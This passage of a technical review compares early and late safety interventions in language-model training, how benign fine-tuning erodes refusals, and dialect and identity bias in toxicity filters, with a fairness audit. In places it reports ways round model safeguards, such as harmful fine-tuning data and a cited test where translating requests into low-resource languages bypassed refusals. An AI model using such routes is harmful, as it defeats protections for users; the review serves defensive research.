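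Starting early also made the models slightly more likely to answer harmless everyday requests under ordinary sampling. With Safe Beam Search, starting early caused slightly more refusals, but more of the remaining answers were helpful.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model can absorb safety lessons more deeply once it has a good grasp of language, while the tag works best when the model has all of training to learn its meaning. Their experiment can't confirm this, because a model that starts on the synthetic text later also sees less of it. They point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of synthetic text, but that could be because a particular amount works best. The reported variation comes from repeated sampling, not repeated pre-training, so small differences between neighbouring starting points may be due to chance.

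### Evidence for starting early

Even starting the interventions 60% of the way through training left 240 billion tokens for them, far more than any ordinary fine-tuning stage uses. Korbak and colleagues tested later starts with their toxicity labels, in models with 124 million parameters trained on 3.3 billion tokens. They used the labels throughout training for one model, only in the last 1.6 billion tokens for another, and only in the last 330 million for a third.

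Labelling throughout training reduced the toxicity of unprompted text more than either late schedule, and the shorter late schedule reduced it least. In a parallel experiment on leaking personal details, the scores were 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with the longer late stage and 0.0023 with the shorter one. Adversarial prompts also drew out toxic text more easily from models trained with late labels.

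However, the shortest schedule was at a disadvantage because adding the two label tokens to a partly trained model made it worse for about the first 100 million tokens, nearly a third of that run. As in the previous experiment, the model that started earliest also saw the most labelled text. Even so, the shortest schedule's 330 million tokens were a tenth of the training budget, while the fine-tuning stages that Korbak and colleagues cite for comparison used between 0.1% and 1.6%.

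Maini and colleagues made a similar comparison with the harmfulness tag at 1.7 billion parameters. After benign fine-tuning, the ASR was about 8% when tagging began in pre-training and about 30% when it began only in instruction fine-tuning. This gap probably overstates how much the tag's timing matters. The 8% matches the result for the complete SafeLM recipe, which includes the synthetic lessons and refusals, while the other model had ordinary pre-training. The synthetic text alone brought the ASR down to 20.0%, according to the paper's text.

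### Evidence that a late start can be enough

Coalson and colleagues applied IF-Guide, which penalizes selected toxic tokens, to finished base models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on up to 800 million tokens cut TP by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3, and about 400 million were enough for a substantial reduction. Perplexity rose by at most 0.5%, and LAMBADA accuracy fell by at most 1.4%.

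Using the penalty from the start of pre-training cut TP further, by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4, but reduced fluency much more. For Pythia-1B, it cut TP ninefold and raised perplexity by 19%. Most developers would prefer to introduce the penalty later, which cut TP by a factor of about 5.5 with almost no change in perplexity.

The largest reduction from intervening late was in Pythia-2.8B, which other researchers had pre-trained on a different corpus. The 400 million tokens used for fine-tuning equaled only 0.13% of its original training. Its fluency result is a little too favorable, because the fine-tuning text and the perplexity test came from the same collection, so fine-tuning could have hidden some damage.

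A larger experiment suggests the same conclusion for a different behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on synthetic stories and articles about AI systems that behave well. They then asked the models to choose, as an AI assistant, between a well-behaved and a harmful action. One model saw this text throughout its 550 billion tokens of training, and another saw a tenth as much of it in an additional billion tokens at the end.

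After identical instruction and preference training, the early version chose the harmful action 13.2% of the time and the late version 15.2%. Before that training, late insertion had changed the models' choices more than early insertion. The late version also lost less general ability, averaging 47% on seven benchmarks, compared with 45% for the early version and 49% for an untreated model. These tests did not measure insults directly, but they show that a small amount of text added late can reduce harmful choices nearly as much as ten times the amount spread over the whole run.

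### What later fine-tuning undoes

Late and early corrections may appear equally effective until someone trains the model again. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) found in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* that small amounts of fine-tuning on ordinary, non-adversarial data significantly changed how often Gemma, Llama and Phi models wrote toxic text. Toxicity also varied in ways that were hard to predict among models that members of the public had fine-tuned and shared.

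Larger models have the same weakness. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 8 to 32 billion parameters gave harmful answers substantially more often after one pass of training on Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, measured how much of this erosion safety pre-training prevents. They also tried to pass the benefit on to models that lacked this pre-training, using *distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's predictions. The student, an ordinary base model, writes responses to prompts from the safety pre-training data. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards those of the teacher, SafeLM. A second term in the loss trains the student on normal instruction data so that it stays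 useful.

The table gives the average ASR on four sets of harmful requests, before and after training for one pass over the math problems in GSM8K. All the models also received the usual safety fine-tuning data.

| Model | Safety method | ASR before | ASR after | Average accuracy, four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM-1.7B | Safety pre-training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Safety fine-tuning only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
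| SmolLM2-1.7B | Distillation from SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safety fine-tuning only | 0.6% | 18.7% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Distillation from SafeLM | 1.7% | 11.6% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Safety fine-tuning only | 0.5% | 16.7% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Distillation from SafeLM | 0.4% | 11.9% | 54.5% |

Both the teacher and the source of the text mattered. SmolLM2's ASR after the mathematics training was 15.8% when it learned from a teacher with only safety fine-tuning, and 15.5% when it learned from responses that SafeLM had written. A student that trains on its own responses gets corrections for the mistakes it makes.

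SafeLM was trained on far less text than SmolLM2, which probably explains most of its low accuracy better than safety pre-training does. In Maini and colleagues' matched comparison, the synthetic safety text hardly changed the average benchmark score. This difference in training text also makes the comparison of durability between SafeLM and SmolLM2 less reliable.

Distillation gave much less protection against deliberate misuse. When Shang and colleagues replaced 10% of the mathematics data with harmful answers, the distilled SmolLM2 had an attack success rate of 51%, compared with 57% after ordinary safety fine-tuning. At 20% the advantage disappeared, while SafeLM stayed at 23%.

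### What might reconcile the results

The studies differ in what they measured and in whether they trained the model again afterwards:

| Study | Size of the late stage, relative to pre-training | Outcome | Tested after further training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | Last 10% or 50% | Toxic language | No | Early better |
| Maini and colleagues | Instruction fine-tuning only | Harmful compliance | Yes | Early better |
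| Shang and colleagues | Fine-tuning only | Harmful compliance | Yes | Early better |
| Coalson and colleagues | Between 0.13% and 20% extra | Toxic language | No | Early removes more, late costs less |
| Tice and colleagues | About 0.2% extra | Choices as an AI assistant | Yes | Nearly equal |

Token budgets explain only part of the disagreement. Korbak and colleagues' late models improved with more labelled text, and typical safety fine-tuning uses very little, but Coalson and colleagues got their largest late reduction with the smallest relative budget. Their penalty may need less training than a label to take effect because it acts directly on words the model has already learned, whereas the model must first learn what a label means.

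The kind of behaviour probably also matters. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems trains a model to answer every question, which works directly against refusing some of them, but it doesn't train the model to insult anyone. A late correction of toxic language might therefore last longer than late refusal training, although the results of Hawkins and colleagues are a reason not to rely on this. Coalson and colleagues did not fine-tune their corrected models on anything else, so it is unknown whether their late correction would last.

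### Advice for developers who control pre-training

The evidence supports starting the intervention within the first 20% of pre-training. If the finished model will use ordinary sampling, starting at the 20% mark is a sensible default. If it will use tags and Safe Beam Search, tagging should begin with the first token. Training on safe text alone is the only schedule to avoid if the model must refuse harmful requests.

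For a penalty on toxic tokens, a late start is the better first choice because it reduces fluency much less than an early start. It also makes the penalty easier to tune, since a developer can save one checkpoint near the end of pre-training and try several strengths from there instead of starting a new run for each.

The effects of intervening at the end of pre-training may not persist through all later training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and cites one study in which the effects tended to disappear after training for reasoning. Developers who plan to train for reasoning should repeat their toxicity tests afterward.

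### Advice for developers who start from a finished model

If nobody will train the model again, late correction is enough for most purposes and is the only affordable option. A developer who also wants to fine-tune the model for a task should do that before correcting the toxicity, then check that task performance has not dropped. Another option is to mix safety examples into the task data, one of the repairs listed in *Lost in Refusal* (2026).

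The hardest case is a model that customers or the public will fine-tune. Distillation from a safety-pretrained model is promising here, but so far the evidence comes from one small teacher and concerns refusals, not toxic language. The developer should fine-tune a copy of the model for one pass on harmless data, then measure TP and ASR again. This test should include languages other than English, because *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that compliance with adversarial requests rose fourfold in some combinations of training and test language. If the scores rise sharply, users will need the corrective data to include in their own fine-tuning.

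## Checking fairness to dialects, groups and languages

Every method requires a person or a classifier to decide which text is toxic. If they misjudge one group's speech more often than another's, a filter removes more of it, a labeller marks more of it as toxic, and the finished model may serve that group worse. Researchers have measured each of these steps, mostly for African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. They usually compare it with White-aligned English, their term for the English typical of white Americans.

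### From raters to classifiers

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. Speakers of African American English understand both sentences as harmless.

They traced the problem to the training data. In two widely used collections of tweets, African American English correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the first and with the label "abusive" at 0.35 in the second. A classifier trained on the first collection wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in White-aligned English. These rates probably understate the gap because they treat the raters' labels as correct. If raters wrongly labeled a tweet offensive and the classifier did too, the error wasn't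 counted. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on each of five collections.

Sap and colleagues also tested whether raters would judge tweets differently if they knew more about the writer. In 42.5% of ratings of tweets in African American English, raters judged that the tweet could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect and to 30.1% when raters were asked to consider the writer's likely race. Some raters may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

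Identity terms cause a related error. People often direct abuse at minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" appear in many toxic training examples, and a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse. Hartmann and colleagues note that an early version of Perspective API scored "I am a gay man" as toxic.

Newer systems still have these problems, though in different forms. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters for image generators on prompts translated into several dialects. One filter wrongly flagged 16% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32% in African American English and 44% in Chicano English. Its rate for Indian English was close to that for standard American English, and its rate for Jamaican English was lower. A different filter missed more toxic prompts in dialect. Changing the threshold does not solve the problem, since *How AI Fails* (2025)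 found more false alarms for African American English at every threshold.

Guard models, which are language models trained to judge safety, also react to identity terms. Stranisci and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard flagged 68% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 44% of those mentioning cisgender people. Llama Guard flagged 38% and 22%, respectively. All these sentences had already triggered at least one filter, so the rates on ordinary web text would be lower.

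A developer can train a classifier to ignore dialect. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training, which penalises a classifier for relying on signs of African American English. They report that the classifier wrongly flagged far less text in the dialect and still detected hate speech almost as accurately.

### What the filters remove

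The best-documented case is the word list that C4's creators used to drop web pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list, using an automatic detector to sort pages by dialect. The list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

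In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% were in clusters of largely sexual pages. Other clusters covered subjects such as medicine, science and law. Of the identity terms tested, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on removed pages. In a small sample of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

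The dialect figures depend on a weak detector. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used the same detector on C4, and their counts imply that the word list removed 37% of the pages in African American English, compared with about 8% of all pages. But when three native speakers checked a sample, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts, and in only 23% of the group where the detector was most confident. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or artists' names. The true removal rate could therefore be higher or lower than 42%. The direction of the effect is more certain, because all 17 grammatical features tracked by a separate classifier became rarer after filtering.

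Keeping more of this text would not be enough to represent the dialect well. Deas and colleagues found that much of the dialect text in C4 is song lyrics or imitation, and that more than a quarter of it may be unsuitable for a model to reproduce.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared whose names several filters remove. They first sorted the filtering strategies in 55 technical reports on language models into eight kinds, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, blocked web addresses and human review. They found that developers now disclose less about their filters than a few years ago. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, described no filtering strategy.

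They then ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. They identified the people named in the text, looked up their gender and origin in a database of 10.8 million people, and counted the mentions that each filter removed. The "post-colonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western women | Post-colonial women | Western men | Post-colonial men |
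|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mentions before filtering* | 22,185 | 5,292 | 85,276 | 15,272 |
| Shutterstock word list | 4.2% | 3.0% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| HateBase slur list | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.8 | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.52% | 0.21% | 0.22% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 11.2% | 15.1% | 17.2% |
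| Similarity to OpenWebText | 33.1% | 33.4% | 44.6% | 42.6% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that word lists and toxicity classifiers always affect women most, but only three of the five lists and classifiers clearly do. The slur list removed a larger share of post-colonial men than of Western women, and the difference for Perspective API is about four mentions per sample.

Part of the gap also comes from what the text is about. Among Western women, the filters most often removed pornographic actors, an occupation that is not among the five most common in the unfiltered text. The benchmark counts a name on a pornographic page the same as a name in a news report, so it cannot show how much of the removal was a mistake.

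Filters differ greatly in what they remove. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. The last two filters in the table, which keep text that resembles a trusted source, removed more mentions of men than of women, but they were poor at removing toxicity. The Wikipedia version discarded 15% of sentences but kept about 90% of those that the other filters had flagged, compared with the 85% it would have kept by discarding sentences at random.

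The benchmark covers only people with entries in Wikidata, and it measures neither dialect nor the behaviour of a trained model.

### Why a small change in share can hide a large loss

Suppose 1% of a corpus is in dialect B, and a filter wrongly removes 12% of the documents in B and 4% of the rest.

| | Before | Removed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in B | 10,000 | 1,200 | 8,800 |
| Other documents | 990,000 | 39,600 | 950,400 |
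| B's share | 1.00% | | 0.92% |

B has lost 12% of its text, but its share of the corpus falls by only 8%, from 1.00% to 0.92%, because the rest of the corpus shrinks too. If the developer replaces the removed text with documents in other dialects, B's share drops further, to 0.88%.

The share also does not show which documents were removed. If 2,000 of B's documents are about health and relationships, and 1,000 of the 1,200 removed documents come from those 2,000, B loses half of its documents on these subjects and 2.5% of the rest, but its overall share is still 0.92%. The training data would still contain the dialect in recipes and sports reports, but much less often in conversations about sexual health. Dodge and colleagues found pages on same-sex relationships among the removed documents, which suggests that real losses also cluster by subject.

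The benchmark by Stranisci and Hardmeier shows the same effect. The Shutterstock list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women but lowered women's share of all mentions only from 21.5% to 21.2%.

### What rewriting may do to a dialect

Rewriting a document instead of discarding it can still remove its dialect. Shao and colleagues report that their HSPD pipeline reduced the variety of words in the text, which they attribute partly to the removal of "non-standard spellings". They consider the rewritten text better in quality, but the change may be a loss for people who normally use such spellings.

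Their main experiments do not test the effect on dialects, but there are two reasons to expect one. A classifier that flags a dialect too often will send more of its harmless text to the rewriter. HSPD also suppresses words that a model trained on hate speech favours, and these could include informal words common in both hate speech and ordinary dialect.

Standardising grammar can also change the meaning. In African American English, "He be driving" means that he drives regularly. A rewriter that changes it to "He is driving" turns a habit into something happening now.

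A developer can test for this with little effort by running the rewriter on several hundred harmless texts in the dialect. Speakers of the dialect can then count how many of its features remain and check whether the meaning has changed.

### Effects on the trained model

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested the last step with GPT-2 Medium, which has about 350 million parameters. They compared four methods:

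- further training on non-toxic comments
- PPLM
- GeDi, which combines the model's token probabilities with those of a smaller model
- generating ten outputs and keeping the least toxic

All four relied on comments that people had labelled for toxicity.

They measured perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, on versions of the same tweets in African American English, and on harmless tweets that mention minority identities. Choosing among finished outputs does not change a model's perplexity, but the other three methods raised it more on the African American English tweets and the identity mentions than on White-aligned English. With PPLM, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on White-aligned English and 4.3 on the tweets with identity mentions.

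Stronger detoxification widened the gap between dialects. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English before detoxification, and about 400 times as high with the strongest GeDi setting tested. Perplexity is a poor guide to usefulness at such extremes, so the fact that the gap widened matters more than its exact size.

People also noticed the difference in generated text. Xu and colleagues gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with those of ordinary GPT-2. The detoxified models wrote worse continuations for African American English, and all of these models tended to change the subject. For example, when a prompt described confronting a man who had disrespected a woman, the model trained on non-toxic comments continued it with "in a dress because I'm in my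 60s".

Xu and colleagues corrected or steered a finished model, but Welbl and colleagues found similar effects when they filtered the corpus before training their 1.4-billion-parameter models. The unfiltered model had almost the same loss on text about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised the loss more on text about female actors. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it. The loss was already much higher on African American English (5.53) than on White-aligned English (4.77), and filtering widened that gap.

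They also used tweets in the two dialects as prompts:

| Model | TP, African American English | TP, White-aligned English | Human toxicity rating, African American English | Human toxicity rating, White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strongest filter | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

According to Perspective API, the models wrote more toxic text after prompts in African American English. The human raters found no clear difference, though with only 100 samples per cell they could have missed a small one. Much of the apparent gap probably comes from the classifier. A developer who trusted the automatic scores might respond by filtering more strongly, which would make the model worse at the dialect without fixing a real problem.

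Many of the classifier's false alarms after filtering involved identity terms. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's texts that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of the strongly filtered model's. One of the researchers read 50 such texts and judged only a third toxic.

### How loss can miss a severe bias

Equal loss across groups does not prove that a model treats them equally. Welbl and colleagues show this with a model that generates a text and then decides whether to accept it. Suppose that it accepts texts about women with a very small probability $\varepsilon$ and all other texts every time. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of a text $x$ about women, the new probability is

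$$p'(x) = \frac{\varepsilon\, p(x)}{Z} \ge \varepsilon\, p(x)$$

Here $Z$ is the share of all generated texts that the model accepts, which is at most 1. For a text of $n$ tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a hundred million and the text has 500 tokens, the increase is at most $18.4/500$, or 0.037. Perplexity would rise by less than 4%, yet the model would almost never write about women. A large gap in loss is good evidence of bias, but a small gap is little evidence either way unless someone also checks what the model writes.

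### Languages other than English

Perspective API covers 18 languages and Detoxify only seven, so developers who switch to Detoxify when Perspective API closes will lose coverage. Scores may not be comparable even between covered languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which Perspective API scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. *GlotCC* (2024), which describes an attempt to clean a web corpus in more than 1,000 languages, reports that many languages have no tool at all.

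Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in 11 languages. They used harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult in order to condemn it, and hateful sentences without slurs or profanity. These are some of the results for two guard models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

| Language | Qwen3Guard, harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard, hate missed | PolyGuard, harmless flagged | PolyGuard, hate missed |
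|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| German | 31% | 16% | 65% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Both models flagged less Hindi text of every kind, so a developer who looked only at false alarms would wrongly conclude that they served Hindi best. They were much better than a smaller Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones in nine languages, but they stayed close to chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi, which widened the gap between the best- and worst-served languages. The test is somewhat unfair to both models because they were designed to judge requests to a chatbot. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety software.

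Sabadin and colleagues describe two multilingual benchmarks. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, models wrote more toxic text in languages with less training data. On RTP-LX, which covers 28 languages, language models used as judges had trouble with subtle harm such as microaggressions.

A method that works in English may fail in another language. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which translating unsafe requests into languages with little training data raised the share that got past a model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. That test concerned refusals and an older model. Whether a reduction in toxic language carries over to other languages probably depends on the method. A penalty on particular English tokens has no direct effect on Hindi insults, but changing a concept the model shares between languages might affect both. Developers have to measure the result in every language the model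 will support.

### Whose judgement should count

All these error rates assume a correct answer, but people disagree about what is toxic. Recruiting raters from the affected group may help, since Jigsaw reports that raters' identities made a statistically significant difference when they labelled comments about identity. But identity is a crude guide to judgement. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that raters' race did not affect how they rated posts in African American English, but that those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call such posts toxic. According to Sabadin and colleagues, these raters were also less likely to recognise anti-Black language as toxic.

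Members of a group also disagree with each other. The three native speakers who worked with Deas and colleagues largely agreed on whether another native speaker had written a text (κ = 0.62). They hardly agreed on whether a model should generate it (κ = 0.19), and agreed no better than chance on whether it was stereotypical. Sabadin and colleagues examined the work of French annotators, who labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless test sentences as hateful.

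Hartmann and colleagues want affected communities to help define toxicity and scores to show how much people disagree instead of averaging the disagreement away. They also argue that classifiers should take into account who is speaking and to whom, because a reclaimed slur means different things from different people. This information would help with social media posts, but a web corpus often lacks it, and a language model has no group membership to settle whether it may use such a word. Context may also help less than expected, since Jigsaw found that seeing the previous comment changed many human judgements but did not improve classifiers.

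A developer who filters a corpus still has to decide whether to keep or remove each document. One reasonable rule is to let speakers of a dialect decide whether a sentence in it is rude, and members of a group decide whether a statement demeans them, since they are best placed to judge. When they disagree among themselves, keeping the text is usually safer if the model will have safety training later.

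### A fairness audit

The audit should cover the classifier, the training text and the finished model, since a problem can enter at any of these points.

1. Measure the classifier's false alarms and misses separately for each group, using texts that speakers have written or checked. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the usual error rate is 10%, it takes about 200 texts per group to detect a group with a rate of 20%, and about 800 to detect one with a rate of 15%. Each kind of error needs its own set of texts.
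2. Check whether the gap between the best- and worst-served groups could be due to chance. With ten groups of 100 texts each and a true error rate of 10% in every group, the observed gap will still average about nine percentage points. Shuffling the results among the groups many times shows how large a gap to expect from chance alone.
3. Score matched texts that say the same thing in two dialects. Ask speakers to confirm that the meaning and the degree of rudeness match. If a language model acts as judge, *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) recommends measuring its agreement with people, its stability across languages and its consistency across dialects.
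4. Count what the filter, labeller or rewriter changes, by dialect and by subject. Report the percentage of each group's text that it affects as well as the group's share of the final corpus.
5. Compare perplexity on harmless text in each dialect before and after the intervention. Divide the increase for one dialect by the increase for the other. For PPLM in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the same calculation for tweets with and without identity mentions gives $4.3/2.1$, or about 2.
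6. Have the model answer questions about each group and questions written in each dialect. People should judge whether the answers are accurate, relevant and respectful, and whether the model refuses or changes the subject more often for some groups. Accuracy alone can miss a difference. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on questions in African American English. The version without safeguards was only 1% less accurate, but its answers scored 11% higher for reading ease, which means simpler language.
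7. Pay several speakers of each dialect or language to review the removed text, the rewrites and the model's output. Record their disagreements, and let them report problems that the other tests did not anticipate.

If the audit finds a gap, changing the classifier's threshold for everyone to reduce false alarms on a dialect will also make the classifier miss more of the abuse written in it. Retraining the classifier on labels from speakers of the dialect deals with the cause. Until then, the developer can exempt the affected text from automatic removal and have speakers review a sample of what the classifier flags.
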